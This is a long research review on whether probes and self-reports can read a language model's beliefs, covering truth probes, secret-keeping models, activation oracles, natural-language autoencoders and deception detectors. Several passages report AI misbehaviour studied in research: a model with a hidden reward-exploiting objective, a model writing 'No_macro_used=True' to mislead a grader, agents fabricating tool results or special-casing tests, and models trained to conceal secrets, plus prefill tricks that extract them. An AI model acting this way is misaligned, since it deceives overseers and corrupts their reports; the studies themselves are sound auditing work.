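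Sometimes a language model has no internal state to report. The program that runs the network applies the temperature setting after the network has computed its scores, so a network asked about its temperature can only infer it from the words already generated. Similarly, Claude may have had no record of how it added 36 and 59, and so no more accurate account to give when it said it had carried the 1.

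A probe alone can't settle which of these explanations is right. A more informative test is to plant a state of the same kind in the model and ask the same question. If the model reports the planted state, its denial on other occasions is some evidence that the state is absent. If it denies the planted state too, we can learn very little from its other denials.

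## Do truth probes read what a model believes?

A model's denials can be uninformative, so researchers have looked for ways to find out what it takes to be true without asking it. The usual tool is a truth probe, which they train to separate true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from false ones. They hope the probe will pick up the model's own record of what is true and keep working when the model says something else.

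### Six topics and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements labelled true or false on six topics, including animals, companies and inventions. One of the false statements was "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they recorded activations from two models with about seven billion parameters and used a small network with three hidden layers as the probe. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about the topic it was tested on.

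Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their best probes were right about 69 to 88 percent of the time on a topic they had not seen. Such a probe has detected something that true statements on different topics share, but these statements also had other things in common, such as nearly all being affirmative. So Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the scientific facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tried again.

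| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The probes often treated a negated statement like the original. They scored below chance on the negated facts, but above the roughly 17 to 19 percent they would have got by ignoring "not" altogether. If they had read truth, the first two columns of results would be about the same. Even after extra training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes did little better than guessing.

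### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels, because a model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and people can't label answers they don't know. A statement and its negation can't both be true, no matter who judges them, so Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations that fits this rule.

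It starts with yes-or-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the model processes both. The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

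L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from outputting one half for everything. The probe's answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half.

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" for the question about cats. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. The probe answers "yes" with a probability of 0.75. Other pairs of probabilities do better or worse:

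| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers and have the same loss, so the method can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent. The loss also keeps falling as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe output of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the model is 99 percent sure.

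Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. The probe seemed to read what the model knew even when the model's answer was false. However, these prompts didn't mislead most of the models, so the evidence for this came mainly from UnifiedQA.

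### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The argument for the method was that few features of a model's activations other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

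[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

which is the lowest possible. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so this probe answers "no" with complete confidence, and it is never inconsistent.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but they might not be linear, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether training would find them in practice. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many of them identified the added word every time. When the prompts instead included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their predictions.

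In a subtler experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text being tested. For new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the others gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the model represents what Alice thinks. In the film experiment, the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. They also found that contrast-consistent search gave answers similar to those of a standard method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which activations vary most, so the consistency rule apparently contributed little to the results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised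 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the underlying problem, which is that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Sometimes it doesn't even remove the most prominent one, which is whether a statement is negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann used the method on plain statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

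Adding more rules of probability wouldn't solve this. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals one. Keeping track of what different people believe would also help a language model predict what they write, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

### Evidence for a general direction

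In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) thought better data might give better results. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements using a few fixed patterns, such as "The city of Paris is in France", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish translations as true or false.

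Vocabulary can't explain why the published probes scored 0.97 on the translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of the number statements alone, and it scored 0.49 on the translations, which is about chance. But probes trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than the published ones. When the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on either "larger than" or "smaller than" statements and tested on the other kind, it scored 0.07, so it was nearly always wrong. This would happen if it had learned to check whether the first number was bigger, which makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false.

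Marks and Tegmark also considered whether their probes detected likely text, since the model learned to predict text. Truth and likelihood mostly go together in affirmative statements but not in negated ones, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still rates France as the most likely country. Across the negated translations, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets like this, so the truth probes must have detected something more than likelihood.

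They then tested whether the model used the direction. They averaged the activations for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and added the resulting vector while the model was judging a Spanish translation. Let d be the probability that the model labels a statement "TRUE" minus the probability that it labels it "FALSE". The size of the effect is

(d for false statements after the change − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements).

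If d is normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85 / 1.0 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model now treats false statements exactly like true ones. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
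| City statements and negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The directions in the top two rows classified the translations about equally well, but one changed the model's answers much more than the other. The direction in the bottom row comes from text that isn't factual at all, which is a problem for treating these effects as proof of a truth direction. It may have worked because likelihood and truth almost coincide in the translations used for this test. The experiment also measured only how the model labeled a statement, not whether it would go on to reason as if "fruta" meant "goat".

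### Where the direction stops working

Why would a probe trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones? *Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed that truth is stored along two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction carries t, and the other carries t × s, which has its sign reversed by a "not". A probe may give some weight to each:

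score = a·t + b·t·s.

For affirmative statements, the score is (a + b)t, so a probe can put its weight on either direction and still classify them correctly. For negated statements, the score is (a − b)t, so the probe gets them backwards if b is larger than a. Training on both kinds of statement keeps the probe from relying on b.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between these directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction that reverses with "not" dominated at layer 7, the two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 got nearly all the negated ones backwards, while one trained in the middle layers worked on both. Some earlier studies may have disagreed because they looked at different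 layers. But this doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last few layers of their model.

Even the general direction didn't extend to statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model's activations did carry the answer, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two.

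The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question, possibly because a model doesn't need to judge a statement it is only reading. Probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to simple facts when the prompt included such a question. The study covered four models with two to nine billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also found that truth probes were fragile to changes in the form of the statements, and attributes this to reliance on superficial resemblance.

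Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right, because a model has some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth and others that work for only one. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth usually worked on the other four, even between empirical facts and claims about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor."

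The same probes failed when the model changed its answer to please someone. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than chance. Chat training seems to have made this worse. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on the model before chat training and 0.62 after it.

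But the user's claim to have a doctorate might have persuaded the model. In that case its new answer was not a lie, and a probe that read its beliefs should not have flagged it. To tell persuasion from flattery, we would need to know which answer the model used afterwards.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did well on each, including the changed answers. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction, but a sum of separate directions could produce the same result. Suppose a model kept the truth of geographical statements in one number and the truth of sums in another, and each number was zero when the topic was different. A probe that added the two numbers would be right on both topics, even though the model had no common record of truth. Such a sum can't easily explain why a probe would transfer to a topic absent from its training data,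 as happened among the five ordinary kinds of truth. Still, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour right answers, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even if a probe can decode it.

### Truth or recall?

Language models often make mistakes by relying on associations they have learned. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, which can help a model say correctly that he taught law there, but can also lead it to say that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling such an association, rather than whether its answer is true.

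In one study, researchers had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the models' attention to the subject's name. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer, since such an answer depended on what the model had learned about the subject. They classed the other wrong answers, such as an arbitrary birthplace for someone the model had learned little about, as unassociated. The table gives AUCs for how well three methods separated each kind of error from right answers in LLaMA-3-8B.

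| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did. Much of the apparent truth signal may therefore show only that the subject is well known. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, where they made up 14 percent of all answers. The probe's score of 0.69 is better than chance, so the activations it reads may still hold some information about truth beyond recall, but not enough for a reliable check.

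Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that guarantees that associated errors depend on attention to the subject, as right answers do. To address this, they also altered activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and again found that associated errors behaved like right answers.

This is a problem for using a probe to check facts, but less clearly a problem for using one to read beliefs. If a model believes Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that reads its beliefs *should* respond to "Chicago" as it does to a true answer, just as a person who sincerely holds a false belief shows no sign of lying. But a probe that tracked only the association between Obama and Chicago would respond in the same way, even if the model relied on "Honolulu" whenever it had to work out which state Obama was born in.

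### What the labels can't teach

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general form of this difficulty in a 2021 report on what they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If thieves tampered with the camera, the diamond might still appear safe after they had taken it. The system might hold information that would reveal the theft, so people would like to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer their questions.

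Researchers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates what the system represents would get every training example right, but so would one that reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two disagree only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right label.

A truth probe trained on labelled statements has the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could have learned instead of truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being believed by most Westerners. Better datasets can rule out some of these properties but not all, because someone has to be able to label every statement. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements in their own datasets can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

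A probe trained on labels also learns to match the facts, whether or not the model believes them. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests his own money accordingly. A probe could likewise turn a model's systematic mistakes into right answers, and so score well by contradicting the model. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point that nobody yet has a well-defined way to label statements by what the *model* knows.

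### Pulling four explanations apart

A successful truth probe might track what is true, what people commonly say, what the model is about to output, or what the model relies on when it works something out. All four agree on "Paris is in France", so a test of which one the probe tracks has to use statements on which they differ.

Suppose a little-known composer was born in Graz, but a model has learned that he was born in Vienna. Suppose also that the model knows that lightning can strike the same place twice, but will agree with a user who insists that it can't. The test could then include these cases:

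| Statement and prompt | True? | Commonly said? | Will the model affirm it? | Does the model rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", asked plainly | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same statement, with a user who insists on it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The composer was born in Vienna", asked plainly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same statement, with a user who insists on Salzburg | No | No | No | Yes |
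| "The composer was born in Graz", asked plainly | Yes | No | No | No |

No two columns are the same. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary statements where the four explanations agree, then test it, without further training, on many statements of each kind to see which column its answers match. A mixed pattern would suggest that the probe combines several of these properties.

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the researcher can't get the answer by asking the model whether the statement is true. The researcher would have to set tasks that require the fact without asking for it. For example, the model could advise whether a tower that lightning struck last year still needs a lightning rod, or plan a trip to the composer's birthplace. These tasks should come in the same conversation, after the user has insisted. If the model then books a hotel in Salzburg, it is treating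 Salzburg as the birthplace, at least for now, and that case belongs in a different row. The same check would help show which of the changed answers in Ying and colleagues' study were flattery.

A match with the last column would still be only a correlation, so the researcher should also change the activation along the probe's direction. If the probe reads what the model relies on, lowering its reading for "Vienna" should change both the travel plans and the answer about the composer's birthplace. If only the answer changes, the direction controls the model's answer about the composer, and the plans depend on something else.

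## Can knowledge a model is trained to withhold be read from inside it?

Researchers usually can't check a reading of a model's beliefs, because nobody knows for certain what the model believes. One way around this is to train a model to use a secret word without ever saying it. Because the researchers know the word, they can check every guess about it, whether the guess comes from a probe or from questioning the model.

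A model that doesn't state what it knows may be able to report the information but have learned not to, which resembles what Stich called blocked access. Or it may use the information without being able to state it, as D.F. used the width of a block. If a small change to the prompt gives no clue to the secret word but makes the model say it, then the model already had a way to report it. If no prompt works, both explanations remain possible.

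### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". With Bob in the prompt, for example, a model accepted a sum only if the first digit of the answer was one too high, so it called 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. They trained eight open models on each of twelve question sets, producing 96 quirky models.

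They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only. On these prompts the right answer is also the model's answer, so a probe could learn to track either one. Bob's prompts show which it learned. In the hardest test, the probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues scored them by

share of gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

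The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on right answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. The best method had an AUC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap between them (0.26 / 0.34). It recovered 89 percent of the gap when the questions didn't also get harder.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when it used all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could learn from questions without labels.

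These probes were tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, with only a new name and harder examples, so their task was easier than that of the probes that failed to detect flattery in Ying and colleagues' study. It is also unclear whether the quirky models were withholding anything. In some prompts, the question was whether *Bob thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, so a model that gives Bob's wrong answer may be describing his belief correctly. The experiment shows that the truth can remain decodable while a model outputs something else, but it doesn't show that the model was concealing the truth.

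### Models that deny knowing

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that it never said and that never appeared in its training data. Another obeyed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but would not reveal them. The third answered questions about health or lifestyle as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while claiming not to know the user's gender. In new tasks, all three used their secrets about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

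A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting with "Yes, it's:". With either technique, the auditor correctly guessed the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90 percent of the time. These models could therefore report their secrets but had learned not to reveal them when asked.

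The secret word was much harder to get. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the prompts worked noticeably better when they asked for it in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor readings from the logit lens and from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These readings helped when the model was answering ordinary questions. Readings from the original models, before they were trained to keep a secret, mostly didn't help, so the useful signal came from the secret rather than the question. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, internal readings still helped with the gender and the instructions, but less than the prompts did.

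A model can refuse to name its secret word without first working out what the word is, so its activations may contain nothing about the word. In that case, a better method of reading them, such as the lens that finds the J-space, wouldn't help.

The way researchers train a secret into a model can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the word and gender models were trained on little besides their secrets, and their activations were biased towards the secret whatever the topic. This made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from inside the model. The researchers fixed this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

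### Descriptions in plain English

A list of words such as "gold", "ring" and "mine" still needs interpreting, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, the oracle's answers revealed that the other model was playing a guessing game with the secret word "tree".

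The usual training for an activation oracle combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is lying could work out what the user wrote and base its answer on that, and the answer might have nothing to do with what the model thinks.

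Training an oracle also requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together, both of which started as copies of the model they were studying. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average squared error

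L = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If L₀ is 10 and L is 3, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

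This loss does not require the description to be in readable English. The networks write English because they are first trained on summaries of text written by Claude, and because a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from that style.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the text that produced the activations, and found false claims "at a substantial rate" that stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

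*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only for a short period at the end made them substantially more accurate without much loss elsewhere. However, the judge that assigned the rewards ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. Auditors can already check claims about the text by rereading it. They most need help with claims about the inner state, where this training gives the least direct help.

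Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be sufficient to reconstruct an activation but still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer outputs "the model believes it is being tested" whenever a prompt has the tidy format of a benchmark. The reconstructor can learn to turn that sentence into the right activation even if the activation represents only the format.

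Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the two networks hadn't developed a private code, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a false description remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

Interventions are more informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. The model dropped the rabbit rhyme in about half of the attempts. In another test, the model preferred even numbers because its prompt said they earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't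 mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but point out that it could still be a record of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, and that steering would have the same effect in either case.

The same difficulty affects tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. The descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. A state that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same results.

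### Audits with an answer key

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's replies during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know about the objective to investigate the model. Three teams discovered it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, did not. The successful teams also questioned the model and searched its training data, so reading its internals doesn't fully explain their success.

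Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to an automated auditor. The auditor found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often with a natural-language autoencoder than with the other tools they compared, and it could succeed without seeing the training data. Auditors may not need to train a new autoencoder for every suspect model, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that one trained on an original model still worked well on lightly retrained versions of it.

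Audits of real models have no known right answer against which to check the descriptions. When testers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, it used one anyway and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". The autoencoder described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which is plausible, but nobody could check it directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This gave the researchers a hypothesis they could test in another way, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

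Bazzani and Mossing built smaller tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to say when a passage was written, what an essay writer's native language was, or how old a blogger was. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Nobody had trained Qwen to keep these facts secret, so this looks more like poor access than concealment. However, the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions had extra training, and it may have inferred some of the answers itself.

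Another test was whether a judge could tell why a model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers removed the mark and asked the last question again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. The judge then tried to work this out from a description of the activation at the mark. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the autoencoder helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

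They also gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of Qwen's activations in these cases included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of descriptions of honest transcripts raised a false alarm. But the detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare autoencoders.

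A reading can also fail because it uses activations from the wrong layer or the wrong part of the text. In a version of the secret-word game with 20 words, descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply mentioned the word far more often than descriptions of later ones. For six of the words, activations from early layers worked better than those from the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Averaging activations over a longer stretch of text made the secret word harder to find but made fabrications easier to find, until the stretch was longer than the fabricated passage. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding won't know which layer, position or length of text to try.

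Longer training didn't always help. The descriptions became better for rebuilding activations but less useful for dating books, which supports Šekrst and Geld's point that the two goals can conflict.

### What a planted secret leaves open

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned their secrets in a single round of extra training. A secret that emerged over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the network and harder to read.

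Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that there is a more basic problem. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need clear examples of a model trying to make someone believe something false, and they don't yet have them. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever it sees a certain name may be more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to use more critical language when summarising loan applications from people of certain nationalities. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this bias. The model might have planned to evade the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing those applicants harshly.

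It is also unclear whether a model is trying to deceive anyone when a prompt asks it to. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks about a security breach the agent has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction without trying to fool anyone.

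A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, though it readily dropped the fictional roles. They think the prompt may have changed its beliefs about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a good lie detector should not have flagged it.

Researchers can try to avoid this by training a belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. The training works only some of the time, and they have to check whether it worked in the same ways they would check any other belief. If they then train the model to deny the belief, they learn little by asking about it. A partial solution is to look for the belief's effects on the model's behavior, since the model that concealed the user's gender still gave advice that was affected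 by it. This works only for beliefs that affect what a model does, and the model might still be playing a role.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors tested on planted secrets work on real deception, though they don't claim the detectors will fail. A detector can also work only if different deceptions have something in common inside the model. A chess program may often use the same kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, without any internal state that stands for that attack, and deception in a language model could be similar. Training can also change how a model represents the same information, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

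They are more hopeful about studying models that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that a program works but quietly adds a special case so that it passes a test it was failing, the edit is evidence that the agent had detected the fault. Even then, the agent may have made the edit because it learned that such edits earn rewards, without planning to mislead the person who reads its report.

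## What must be shown before an internal state is called a model's belief?

If a coding agent hides a fault it failed to fix, some state inside it probably represents the fault. Calling that state a belief requires more, and there is no agreed standard for what else must be shown. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, after finding that earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". They look for an internal representation of whether a sentence is true, or how likely it is to be true, that the model uses to work out what to write.

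Researchers look inside the model because the usual way of measuring a person's confidence doesn't work on a model. They can ask a person for the probability x that a claim is true, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 70 percent sure can expect 79 cents from saying 0.7 but only 75 cents from saying 0.9, and so has a reason to answer honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and offering it may not give the model any incentive. But researchers can read and change every number the model computes, which they can't do with a person.

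### Four criteria

The first criterion is accuracy. A probe's outputs should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple topics such as whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. Accuracy can be tested only on settled facts, so it leaves out claims such as "humans have free will", where people might most like to know what a model thinks. As with the earlier truth probes, a probe could also score well by tracking what people commonly accept.

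Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. If a probe gives 0.8 to "Paris is in France" and 0.7 to "Proust was a French author", its reading for both together has to lie between 0.5 (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) and 0.7. It should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe reads what the model believes, because common opinion can be coherent too.

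Uniformity means that one decoding method works on every subject, from cities to job applicants. A model that stored truth along a single direction but reversed it for some topics would fail this requirement. The requirement is partly for researchers' benefit, since it would let them read beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. They also expect the standard to change with the available tools. If the truth of "A and B" reliably appeared in later layers than the truth of A, a method that read each from the right layers would count as uniform. But a signal can be uniform even if the model doesn't use it, as Ying and colleagues' steering results suggested.

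The last criterion, use, is that the model tends to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief". Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter then pushed the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommended the newspaper instead, that would be evidence of use.

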